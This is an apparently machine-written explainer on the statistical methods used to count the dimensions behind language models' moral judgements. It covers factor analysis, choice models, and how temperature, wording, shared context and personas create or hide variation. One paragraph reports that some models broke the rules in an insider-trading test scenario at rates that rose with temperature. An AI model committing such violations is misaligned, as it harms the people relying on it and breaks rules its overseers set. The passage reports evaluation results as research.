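# Statistical tests of how many dimensions underlie language models' moral judgements

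## What it means for one dimension to explain moral judgements

Large language models can rate how wrong an act is, agree or disagree with a moral statement, or choose between two outcomes in a dilemma. Researchers use statistical methods from psychology and economics to work out how many separate considerations lie behind these answers. The answers might all depend on a single quantity, such as the total welfare of everyone involved, or they might depend on several considerations, such as welfare, honesty, loyalty and who inflicts the harm, which can favour different judgements. In the first case, people tend to say that "one dimension" explains the judgements. But the phrase has at least three meanings, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other two.

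### The footbridge and the switch

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can save them only by pushing a stranger off a footbridge onto the tracks. In a companion case, the bystander can save them by pulling a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In both cases, acting saves five people and kills one, so the two cases deserve the same answer if only total welfare counts. If it also matters whether someone inflicts harm directly, it can be right to pull the switch and wrong to push.

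A language model that approves of the switch and condemns the push is therefore responding to something besides the death toll. Approval of both is harder to interpret, because the model may give direct harm no weight, or may give it less weight than a net saving of four lives. Approval is ambiguous in people too. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) reviews several studies that found more approval of such sacrifices among people with psychopathic traits, who tend to have little concern for others' welfare. Refusals are also ambiguous. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on these dilemmas, describes a model of people's responses with three components: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Someone who refuses to push may be following a norm against killing, or may just prefer not to act.

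### Ratings and choices

The evidence comes in two forms. One is a table of ratings, called the response matrix, in which each row is a respondent and each column is an item. An item is a single moral question, statement, vignette or dilemma. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 language models from six companies rate 116 short descriptions of behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), which gives a matrix of 21 rows and 116 columns. The matrix doesn't record what each description is about, so a statistician looks at which columns rise and fall together from row to row. If the language models that judge disobedience harshly also judge disloyalty harshly, an unobserved variable may influence both. Statisticians call such a variable a factor, and the strength of an item's dependence on it the item's loading.

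The other form is a list of choices between options whose attributes the researcher knows. In the footbridge case, pushing kills one person and involves direct harm, while holding back lets five people die and involves none. A choice model (a statistical formula, not a language model) gives each attribute a weight, sums the weighted attributes into a utility for each option, and makes the option with the higher utility the more likely choice. Researchers can estimate the weights by varying the number of lives at stake. If a language model approves of pushing one person to save five but not to save two, then direct harm counts for more than one net life and less than four. A welfare-only model sets the weight on direct harm to zero, so that only total welfare, which the researcher has to specify in advance, affects the choice.

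### Three questions

With these two kinds of data, researchers try to answer three different questions:

1. Do language models differ from one another along one factor or several?
2. Does one language model weigh one attribute or several?
3. Do one language model's choices fit one ranking of the options?

The question about differences comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, that psychological tests measure individual differences in constructs, which are abstract attributes such as personality traits. Because the method relies on differences between respondents, it cannot detect anything they all share.

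Suppose three language models rate an action's wrongness by adding one point for each death and a penalty if the agent inflicts the harm directly. The models differ only in the size of the penalty.

| Language model | One death, no direct harm | One death, direct harm | Two deaths, direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (penalty 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B (penalty 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C (penalty 2) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

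The last two columns rise together from A to C, and one factor accounts for every difference between the models in the table. But B and C each weigh two attributes. The factor is unrelated to the number of deaths, because all three models count deaths in the same way.

If A and C were copies of B, every row would read 1, 2, 3 and no column would vary. Factor analysis usually starts from the correlations between columns, which are undefined for a column that never varies because the formula divides zero by zero. Comparing the three models would therefore reveal no factors, even though each one weighs two attributes, and the result would be the same if they shared twenty more values.

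Language models that each weigh a single attribute can also give ratings that no single factor explains. Suppose one model condemns only killing, another only lying and a third only disloyalty, and each rates the act it condemns 4 and the other two 0. The ratings of any two acts then have a correlation of −0.5 across the models. A single factor can't produce this pattern, because if ratings of killing and lying move in opposite directions along the factor, and ratings of killing and disloyalty do too, then ratings of lying and disloyalty have to move together.

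### One utility is not one value

The question about rankings is a weak test of "one dimension", even though a ranking puts all options on a single line, because one number per option can reproduce any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set. A ranking is complete if it covers every pair of options, with ties allowed. It is transitive if P ranks at least as high as R whenever P ranks at least as high as Q and Q at least as high as R. Each option's number can be the count of options that it beats or ties with, including itself. If P ranks at least as high as Q, transitivity guarantees that P beats or ties with everything that Q does, so P's number is at least as high. If P ranks strictly above Q, P's count also includes P, which Q's count does not, so P's number is strictly higher. Economists call such a number a scalar utility.

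Nothing in the argument depends on where the ranking came from. Here is a language model that adds up five values, with weights of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1:

| Option | Welfare (×3) | Avoiding direct harm (×2) | Honesty (×1) | Fairness (×1) | Loyalty (×1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

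Its choices fit the ranking S, P, Q, R perfectly. A single-ranking model, in which one ordering plus some noise produces all the choices, would pass every test on these data. A welfare-only model would fail, because it puts P first and has Q and S tied. So "one dimension" in the sense of one utility is a much weaker claim than "welfare only". It means that the choices are consistent with one ranking, whatever that ranking is based on. A researcher who left out option S could easily miss the difference, because welfare alone would then give the order P, Q, R, exactly as the five values do.

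Choices can also fail to fit any ranking. Suppose a language model compares two options on three attributes and picks whichever wins on at least two. If P scores 3, 2, 1, Q scores 2, 1, 3, and R scores 1, 3, 2, then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. No utility can represent these choices, because P's utility would have to be higher than itself. Using several attributes doesn't always cause this problem, as the five-value model above shows, and a model that uses only one attribute can also fail to fit a ranking. For example, a language model might look only at the number of lives saved but treat any difference smaller than two as a tie. It is then indifferent between saving 10 and 11, and between 11 and 12, yet it prefers saving 12 to saving 10.

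Language models complicate this because they often give different answers when asked the same question again. A single cycle may be noise, or the language model may behave like a mixture model, in which each choice comes from one of several rankings, each with its own probability. Telling these apart requires stochastic transitivity, a version of transitivity for probabilities.

### Where the hypotheses come from

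Most hypotheses that researchers test on language models come from an older dispute about people's moral judgements. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek developed, is the best-known pluralist account. It posits five intuitive concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care and fairness form an "individualizing" group, while loyalty, authority and sanctity form a "binding" group. A later version of the theory adds liberty.

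Two survey instruments are based on the theory. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items, which *Future of nature, our future*, a survey study from Poland and Sweden, describes as two sets of 15, all answered on six-point scales. In the first set, respondents rate how relevant a concern is to their moral decisions, such as whether someone acted unfairly. In the second, they rate how much they agree or disagree with a statement. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, by Scott Clifford and colleagues, are the short descriptions that Kirgis used. Each describes one violation, such as a student copying a classmate's answers, and the respondent rates how wrong it is.

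A questionnaire designed around five moral foundations need not produce five factors. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a validation study of Dutch translations, compared models with one, two, three and five factors on the same items. When Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested previously proposed models on 2,271 people, none fitted adequately. They built a new model and replicated it in further samples. It has seven foundations, higher-level factors for the individualizing and binding groups, and above those a general factor that may be partly acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever it says. The same questionnaire can therefore support a count of seven, two or one, depending on the level counted, and the single general factor may not be about morality.

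Some psychologists disagree with the pluralists and think that perceived harm underlies all moral judgement. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim. They predict that people judge an act more immoral the more closely it fits this template, and they treat the foundations merely as categories, like genres of music. Critics usually object that people condemn harmless acts, such as consensual incest. Schein and Gray reply that researchers declared these acts harmless but participants do see harm in them. Their monism is limited, since they hold that norm violations and negative feeling also contribute to condemnation and accept that cultures moralise different values.

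Schein and Gray's theory counts as harm whatever the respondent perceives as harm, which can include damage to a soul or to the nation. It therefore does not imply a model in which only welfare matters and welfare is specified in advance. Schein and Gray also think that causation runs both ways, so that people judge harmful acts to be wrong and come to see acts they judge wrong as harmful. One would therefore expect a high correlation between ratings of harm and ratings of wrongness whether or not harm comes first.

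How many attributes people weigh and how many dimensions describe their differences are separate questions, as a recent defence of the harm account shows. Womick, Kubin and colleagues argue that American liberals and conservatives both base morality on harm but disagree about who is vulnerable to it. In one of their studies, as reported in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026), 484 people gave their views on eight political issues, and beliefs about vulnerability explained variation in those views that moral foundations did not. This is evidence that harm matters, but it does not show that the foundations add nothing. Even if the account is right and everyone weighs one attribute, the researchers still need four clusters of potential victims (the environment, marginalised groups, the powerful and the divine) to describe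 how people differ.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* that studies of humans often recover several dimensions, but that these dimensions correlate. That seems a fair reading, and it means that many data sets will offer some support both for a single dimension and for several.

### Two parts of utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is the moral theory closest to a welfare-only model, since only total well-being counts in judging an act. Kahane and colleagues argue that in ordinary people, utilitarian thinking splits into two parts. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's welfare, even at great cost to oneself. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt innocent people for a greater good. Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures impartial beneficence with five statements, such as that people should feel obliged to give a kidney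 to someone who needs it. It measures instrumental harm with four, such as that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7.

The two subscales hardly correlated in the general public, with r = 0.04 among 960 people and 0.14 among 282, but the correlation was 0.75 among 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy. The same nine statements therefore measure two nearly independent dimensions in the general public and something close to a single dimension in moral philosophers. Kahane and colleagues had predicted this, since philosophers tend to accept or reject utilitarianism as a package. Their recruitment probably also raised the correlation. They deliberately approached groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it, and a sample with many people who score high on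 both subscales and many who score low on both will show a strong correlation. Similarly, the number of factors found in language models' responses depends partly on which models a researcher includes.

The design of the scale also partly explains why it has two factors. An exploratory analysis of 77 candidate statements produced four. The researchers dropped one, on truth-telling and promises, and later another, on traditional morality, because the fit was worse and because they judged those topics less distinctive of utilitarianism. These choices were reasonable for a short scale of utilitarian leanings, but they mean that the number of remaining factors does not show how many dimensions moral judgement has.

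In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the nine statements to 15 language models, in six wordings and ten times each. Most models endorsed impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. These results are average levels of endorsement, which don't show whether the models differ from one another along one factor or two.

These questionnaires all yield ratings. Data on choices usually come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The scenarios vary nine attributes, including the number of lives, the victims' ages and whether the car has to swerve. Because the researchers set these attributes, they can estimate a weight for each.

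### Likelihood and held-out prediction

To choose between one dimension and several, researchers need to measure how well each hypothesis fits the answers. The basic measure is the likelihood, which is the probability of getting the observed answers if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a researcher asks a language model the footbridge question ten times and it approves of pushing seven times. If the chance of approval is 0.5, the probability of this particular sequence of answers is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. If the chance is 0.7, the probability is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022, which is 2.3 times as high. These products become tiny as the number of answers grows, so statisticians use their natural logarithms, here −6.9 and −6.1, where the higher value indicates the better fit.

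At one stage in developing the Oxford scale, Kahane and colleagues had 15 statements and compared a one-factor model with a three-factor model. They report an Akaike Information Criterion of 55,152 for one factor and 53,254 for three. This criterion is twice the number of free parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better. The three-factor model has only three more parameters, so its log-likelihood must be about 952 higher. Averaged over 960 participants, that difference makes a typical person's answers about 2.7 times as probable under three factors as under one.

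Such comparisons are valid only when both hypotheses are tested on the same answers. Kahane and colleagues also cite the low criterion value of their final two-factor model, 31,610, as evidence for it. But that model covers only nine of the 15 statements, and the value falls almost automatically when there are fewer answers to fit. The near-zero correlation between the subscales is much better evidence for two dimensions.

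Another weakness of likelihood is that it favors hypotheses chosen to fit data already seen. In the footbridge example, the researcher picked 0.7 after seeing seven approvals in ten. If the next ten answers contain five approvals, a chance of 0.5 again gives them a probability of 0.00098, while 0.7 gives only 0.00041, so 0.5 now does better. Held-out prediction addresses this problem by fitting each hypothesis on some of the data and scoring it on the rest. A hypothesis with more attributes or factors can nearly always match the data it was fitted to at least as well as a simpler one nested inside it. On held-out data, the extra attributes or factors help only if they capture a pattern that recurs.

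The choice of held-out data depends on the claim. Further repeats of the same dilemma test little more than whether the answer frequencies are stable. New dilemmas test whether the weights on lives and on direct harm carry over to other numbers and other victims. To test a claim about how language models differ, a researcher can hide some of each model's answers and predict them from the rest. None of these tests can separate rival hypotheses that agree across the whole data set. In the five-value example, a researcher who offers only P, Q and R could hold out thousands of choices and still find that welfare alone predicts the order correctly every time, so separating the hypotheses requires an option like S.

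## Where variation in the answers comes from: models, repeated samples and temperature

Other methods besides factor analysis also need answers that vary. A choice model needs choices that change when the number of lives or the manner of killing changes. Tests for a single ranking often compare how frequently a language model picks each option, and these frequencies carry little information if they are all 0% or 100%.

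People disagree, so a survey of people usually produces variation by itself. With language models, researchers have to decide where the variation should come from. They can question different models or sample one model's answers repeatedly. They can also tell a model to answer as different people, reword the items, or change the order of the answer options. A factor describes whatever differs between the rows of the data, so this decision determines what the factor can mean.

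### How temperature affects variance

To answer a multiple-choice item, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the sampling temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, and as T grows, all tokens become closer to equally likely. If only two answers have appreciable scores and those scores differ by d, the higher-scoring answer has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

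With a gap of 5, the results are as follows. The variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

| Temperature | Probability of the favoured answer | Variance | Expected number of other answers in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 7 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 0.070 | 76 |

The probability depends only on the ratio of the gap to the temperature, so a gap of 10 at T = 2 gives the same 99.3% as a gap of 5 at T = 1. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score, so choice models confound temperature with the attribute weights.

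### Answers that barely vary

At a gap of 5 and a temperature of 1, a researcher who asks the question 100 times has a 51% chance of getting the same answer every time. If that happens, the question's column is constant and the researcher has to drop it. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) had to leave GPT-4 Turbo out of its factor analysis because some items in both personality questionnaires never varied across 401 runs.

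A few deviating answers can be worse than none, because the correlations can then be computed but depend on a handful of rows. Suppose a matrix has 400 rows, and two of its items each have 397 approvals and three disapprovals. If the six disapprovals fall in six different rows, the correlation between the items is −0.01. If one row contains disapprovals of both items, the correlation is 0.33, and if two rows do, it is 0.66.

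In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each, at a temperature of 1. They couldn't analyse six of the studies as planned because at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a question that the analysis depended on, which they called the "correct answer" effect. One of the six was a trolley study. All 1,030 runs judged it impermissible to push a man in front of the trolley, while 36% judged it permissible to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Among people, 11% in the original study and 17% in a large replication found pushing permissible. The pushing item best separates direct harm from the death toll, but it had no variance in GPT-3.5's answers and so couldn't have correlated with any other item.

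GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and the results of later studies are more mixed. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) asked four language models whom a robot should help first, with 100 samples per condition at a temperature of 0.7. The answers were highly deterministic when the choice was between a larger and a smaller group, but not in every condition. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) collected 129,156 judgements of everyday conflicts from four models. When the models were asked again, their judgements changed in 4% to 13% of cases.

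Raising the temperature often makes little difference to the answers. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, had Llama 3.3 70B rate people's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". At a temperature of 1, every sentence with "only" got the top rating in all 20 runs. The answers remained highly stable when they tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on a subset of the sentences. This can happen when the model strongly favours one answer. If there are two possible answers and their logits differ by 10 or more, the softmax still gives the favoured one a probability of at least 99.3% at a temperature of 2.

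Other models are closer to a tie between answers, and temperature affects their choices a great deal. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) repeated an insider-trading scenario at a range of temperatures. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to break the rules at every setting, and Mistral Small 3.2 broke them in 59% to 76% of runs. But the violation rates of DeepSeek and Qwen models rose about tenfold with temperature, and one model's rate changed by as much as 48 percentage points. At a fixed temperature, violation rates differed by 3 to 10 points across six batches of 300 runs. Chance could account for much of that, since the highest and lowest of six such estimates typically lie about seven points apart when the true rate is 50%.

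There are also limits on how far a researcher can raise the temperature. OpenAI fixed it at 1 for early reasoning models such as o1, so researchers could not vary it. If a matrix includes such a model, its rows are comparable only if the other models also run at 1. High temperatures can also garble the answers, which adds variation unrelated to moral judgement. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on exam questions was stable up to a temperature of 1, but that above this the text quickly became incoherent, and accuracy reached zero at around 1.6.

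### Why repeated samples of one model contain no factor

Suppose a researcher asks one language model 50 moral questions, 400 times each, keeping the prompt and temperature the same. The researcher sends each question in a separate call, a single request that the model answers without memory of other requests. The researcher then puts one answer to each question into each row of a table, as though the row were one person's questionnaire.

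Take two of the questions, and let X and Y be the answers in the same row, coded 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. Their covariance is

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y],

where E means the expected value. E[XY] is the probability that the model approves in both cases. Because the calls are independent, this equals the probability of approval in one case times the probability of approval in the other, which is E[X]E[Y]. The covariance is therefore exactly zero. The same argument works for ratings, and for every pair of questions.

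Factors explain correlations, and there are none here. The rows are arbitrary, because the answers in a row are connected only by the researcher's decision to write them on the same line. Shuffling the 400 answers within each column would produce an equally legitimate matrix.

The result doesn't depend on what the language model values. A model that weighs only welfare and a model that weighs five values would both have expected correlations of zero. In a sample of 400 rows, noise would scatter either model's correlations around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Raising the temperature can give a constant item some variance, which makes its correlations computable, but their expected value is still zero.

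Sampling one model many times differs from surveying many people mainly in the source of the variation. People differ in temperament and upbringing, which affect each person's answers to several questions at once. According to Brousse and Radpour, the variation across runs of one model is noise around a single fixed judgement.

The derivation assumes that nothing else changes while the researcher collects the data. If a company updates its model halfway through, and the researcher fills the matrix row by row, the early and late rows come from different models. It therefore makes sense to treat the model version and date as part of what one is measuring, as Huang (2026) does in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*.

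### Factors that come from temperature or wording

If something does differ between rows, it can create correlations even though every question gets a separate call. Call the thing that differs Z. It could be the temperature, the prompt, the persona or the language model. The law of total covariance splits the covariance into two parts:

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | Z)] + Cov(E[X | Z], E[Y | Z])

The first part is the average covariance among rows with the same Z, which is zero for separate calls. The second is the covariance between the expected answers as Z changes. If a change in Z raises the expected answers to both questions, the answers correlate.

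Suppose a language model favours approval on two items, each with a logit gap of 5, and the researcher runs half of the rows at a temperature of 0.5 and half at 2. For both items, the probability of approval is 99.995% in the cooler rows and 92.4% in the hotter ones. With one answer per cell, the correlation between the items is only 0.04, because sampling noise is much larger than the effect of temperature. If each cell instead contains the share of approvals in 100 calls, most of the noise averages out and the correlation is 0.80. Averaging more calls therefore strengthens the apparent evidence for a factor that only reflects the difference in temperature.

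A third item, which the model disapproves of with the same gap, would correlate at −0.80 with the other two, because raising the temperature makes approval of it more common. The resulting factor has positive loadings for everything the model approves of and negative loadings for everything it rejects, so it could easily be mistaken for a moral outlook. For example, most models in *The Greatest Good Benchmark* endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. If a researcher sampled such a model at several temperatures, its endorsement of beneficence would fall and its endorsement of harm would rise as the temperature rose, and the two would look like opposite ends of one dimension.

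Some real studies vary the temperature in this way. Peereboom and colleagues drew a temperature at random for each run, though they also repeated the analysis at fixed values. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of personality scores at different temperatures, reports that temperature accounted for 34% of the variance in neuroticism and 25% of the variance in extraversion. It found no significant relation between temperature and the other three traits. An item that measures neuroticism and one that measures extraversion could therefore correlate only because both vary with temperature.

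The easiest way to avoid this is to analyse each temperature separately. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) ran its models at three or four temperatures to get more variance, and scored each combination of model and temperature on its own. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, describe another option for rating scales. They note that raising the temperature tends to pull the average rating towards the middle of the scale, and they reweight the probabilities to undo this:

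qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

Here pₖ is the original probability of rating rₖ, and they choose β to keep the average rating the same. They use the method to match the diversity of human answers, but it would also remove the false factor, because the expected answers would no longer depend on T. The method can't help with yes-or-no items, where the average determines the whole distribution.

Wording and option order can also make answers vary, often more than temperature does. In runs by Park and colleagues, GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative 99.6% of the time. When they reversed the order of the options, it described itself as strongly liberal 99.3% of the time. If a researcher mixed the two orders equally, an item that had been constant would have almost the maximum possible variance, all of it due to option order. It would then correlate with any other items whose answers follow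 the option order.

Answers still vary at a temperature of zero. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), repeating a question at that setting gave the same answer 92% to 99% of the time, but retelling a dilemma in five ways changed the choice in 31% to 43% of sets. For van Nuenen's everyday conflicts, superficial rewording changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of variation found when models are asked the same question again. Telling the story from another person's point of view changed 24.3%.

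*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that framing had a larger effect at a temperature of zero than at 0.7 across seven models, and took this as a sign that sampling noise hides instability. A simpler explanation is that a model at a temperature of zero always gives its more likely answer. If the probability of approval at a temperature of 1 is 60% under one wording and 40% under another, these become 100% and 0% at a temperature of zero, so a swing of 20 points becomes one of 100. Answers at a temperature of zero therefore don't show how strongly a model favours one answer over the other.

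### Questions that share a context

A researcher could instead put the whole questionnaire into one prompt. The model then answers the questions one after another, and each answer becomes part of the text that influences the next. The answers within one questionnaire are no longer independent, so correlations can arise even if the prompt, the model and the temperature never change.

Each run now resembles a person with a consistent outlook, but the consistency may come from the model copying its earlier answers. Suppose a model samples its first rating, then for each later item either repeats that rating, with probability one half, or draws a fresh one from the same distribution. The later items then correlate at 0.5 with the first and at 0.25 with one another. A single factor, equal to the first rating, reproduces these correlations exactly, with a loading of 1 on the first item and 0.5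 on the rest.

Some evidence suggests that early answers influence later ones. When Park and colleagues reversed the options and GPT-3.5 called itself liberal, its later ratings of moral concerns also moved closer to those of human liberals, which they call post-hoc rationalisation. But reversing the options also changed the prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own answer. The carry-over was also weak, because even when GPT-3.5 called itself liberal, its ratings resembled those of human conservatives more than those of human liberals.

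Researchers can check for carry-over by shuffling the items in each run. If an item's loading depends more on its position than on its content, the factor comes from the format. They can also ask each item in a separate call. If the correlations disappear, they depended on the shared context. They would still be informative, because people also use language models in long conversations, but they would reflect how a conversation develops rather than a stable set of values that the model applies to every question.

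### Personas as respondents

Another approach is to give the language model a different persona in each row, such as a 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. This can produce both variance and covariance, but it doesn't always. Park and colleagues gave the model random combinations of demographic characteristics for the footbridge item, and it still judged pushing impermissible in all 982 runs.

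When personas change the answers, they tend to change them too predictably. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as these people and compared the results with the participants' own answers. The personas accounted for variance equal to 0.62 of the variance in human answers for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini. Among the real participants, the same characteristics accounted for only 0.19. Repeating a question with the same persona added little variation, only 12% of the human variation that the characteristics left unexplained.

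Suchecki and Florès measured the number of dimensions with the participation ratio, which would be 15 if the 15 answers were uncorrelated and equally variable, and 1 if a single dimension accounted for all the variation. It was 9.7 for the human participants, but 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. A factor analysis of personas could therefore underestimate how many dimensions moral judgement has in the people the personas describe.

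The choice of personas also limits the number of factors. With two personas, such as a liberal and a conservative, the expected answer to each item can take only two values, so a single factor accounts for all the covariance between answers from separate calls. With k personas, there can be at most k − 1 factors, and the same limit applies to k temperatures, prompts or language models. A researcher who writes 1,000 personas that differ only in how conservative they are should still expect something close to one factor.

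*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) found that prompts with more information about a person led to more varied answers, though they still varied much less than people's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 language models profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them fill in 68 workplace items. The answers within a single questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for the employees themselves. They warn that overly consistent answers like these make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is.

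Even if the variance did match, it might not reflect real differences. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, point out that extra dispersion can also come from bias or noise. In any case, a factor that emerges from personas describes how one language model associates kinds of people with kinds of answers. It doesn't show how language models differ, or which considerations affect the model's answers when it has no persona to imitate.

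### Getting useful variation

Researchers can remedy constant answers by reading the first-token probabilities instead of sampling. Suppose three language models favour the same one of two answers, with logit gaps of 4, 6 and 8. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities for that answer are 98.2%, 99.75% and 99.97%. If a researcher takes 20 samples from each model, the chance that all 60 answers will be the same, making the item seem constant, is about two in three. But the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), recover the gaps of 4, 6 and 8 exactly, so the item distinguishes between the models.

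Next-token probabilities also remove the need to sample at several temperatures. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used next-token scores from five OpenAI models to calculate moral questionnaire results across a range of temperatures. For the smallest models, the calculated results agreed well with those from 50 samples at each of three temperatures.

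For one model at a fixed prompt, though, the probabilities fill only a single row. This restates the independence result, because any number of separate samples would add no information beyond that row, and a single row has no correlations.

First-token probabilities work less well for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, so the first token is the start of the reasoning. A researcher could read the probabilities where the answer begins, but by then the reasoning has usually settled on a conclusion, so they will be close to 0 or 1. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the chains of thought the model might have written, and estimating it requires sampling many of them. Temperature also affects every token in the chain, so the simple formula for two answers no longer predicts what a change in temperature will do. Some companies also don't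 release token probabilities.

The only direct way to learn more about how language models differ is to add more models, but there aren't many to choose from. Kirgis's matrix has 21 rows, one per model, and with so few, correlations between unrelated items will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Models from the same company also tend to share training data and methods, so 21 models may provide less information than 21 unrelated respondents would.

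Harder items help whatever the rows of the data represent, because answers vary most when the options are nearly tied. Van Nuenen found that unstable verdicts were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. A researcher could look for such cases by changing the numbers in a dilemma until the model's answers split. But a questionnaire made up of close calls leaves out the judgements on which the models' answers vary least, and its factors may not apply to those judgements.

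Varying the test items is the best way to find out which considerations affect a single model's moral judgements. For example, changing the number of lives at stake in the footbridge case puts bounds on the weight of direct harm in those judgements. This works even at temperature zero, when repeated answers to the same version of the dilemma barely vary.

To study social bias, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, asked 11 language models to rate short descriptions of people or situations. They varied several attributes at once and estimated how much each one changed the rating. One of their four experiments used 192 descriptions. Each model rated each description 200 times with the scale labels in the original order and 200 times with them reversed, which gave 76,800 answers per model. They clustered the standard errors by description because repeated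 ratings of the same description are not independent evidence about the attributes.

Researchers can deliberately vary the form of a question as well as its content. Huang asked ten models about 20 moral dilemmas in many forms, at a temperature of 1. Some forms asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it. Suppose a model answers yes to "do you approve?" 90% of the time and no to "do you oppose?" 30% of the time. Both answers favour the action, and their probabilities are written p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.3. Huang's formulas split these into a stance, p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.2, and a tendency to answer yes, p₊ − p₋ = 0.6. A researcher who asked only the first question would see strong support for the action.

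Such pulls can be very large. With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, which Huang attributes to the word "no" and the position of the options. The size of the pull also varied greatly between models. If a response matrix has models as rows and asks every item in the same form, these differences will push many columns up or down together, and the researcher may find a factor that has little to do with the dilemmas. Asking each item in both forms and using only the stance removes the pull towards a particular word. But Huang found that some newer models instead favoured an affirmative verdict, however it was worded, and detecting this required neutral labels such as A and B.

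## Factor analysis of moral response matrices

Factor analysis models the correlations between the columns of a response matrix using a small number of unobserved factors. The researcher has to decide how many factors to keep, and claims that a single dimension is enough depend heavily on that decision.

### The factor model

The standard model is

x = Λf + e

Here x is one respondent's answers to p items, each measured from the item's average, and f is the respondent's scores on k factors. Λ is a table of loadings with one row per item and one column per factor. The last term, e, is the part of each answer that is specific to the item, including noise. The model assumes that these specific parts are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. The covariances between items are then

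Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ contains the correlations between the factors and Ψ contains the variances of the specific parts. Ψ is zero off the diagonal, so any covariance between two different items has to come from the factors.

With one factor and standardised items, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. Suppose ratings of killing, theft and lying have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Killing and theft then correlate at 0.72, killing and lying at 0.45, and theft and lying at 0.40. A researcher who knows only the correlations can recover the loadings. For killing, the squared loading is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81. If all three correlations were −0.5, as when three language models each condemn a different act, the squared loading would have to be −0.5, which is impossible.

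Three items are a weak test of a one-factor model, because one factor can reproduce many sets of three correlations exactly. Four items have six correlations but only four loadings, and a single factor requires that r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃. Real data never satisfy these equalities exactly, so researchers have to judge whether the deviations are small enough.

### Factors and principal components

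Estimating the loadings is called extraction. The minimum-residual method finds the loadings that minimise the squared differences between the observed correlations and the ones the model implies. Maximum likelihood finds the loadings that make the observed correlations most probable, usually on the assumption that the answers are normally distributed.

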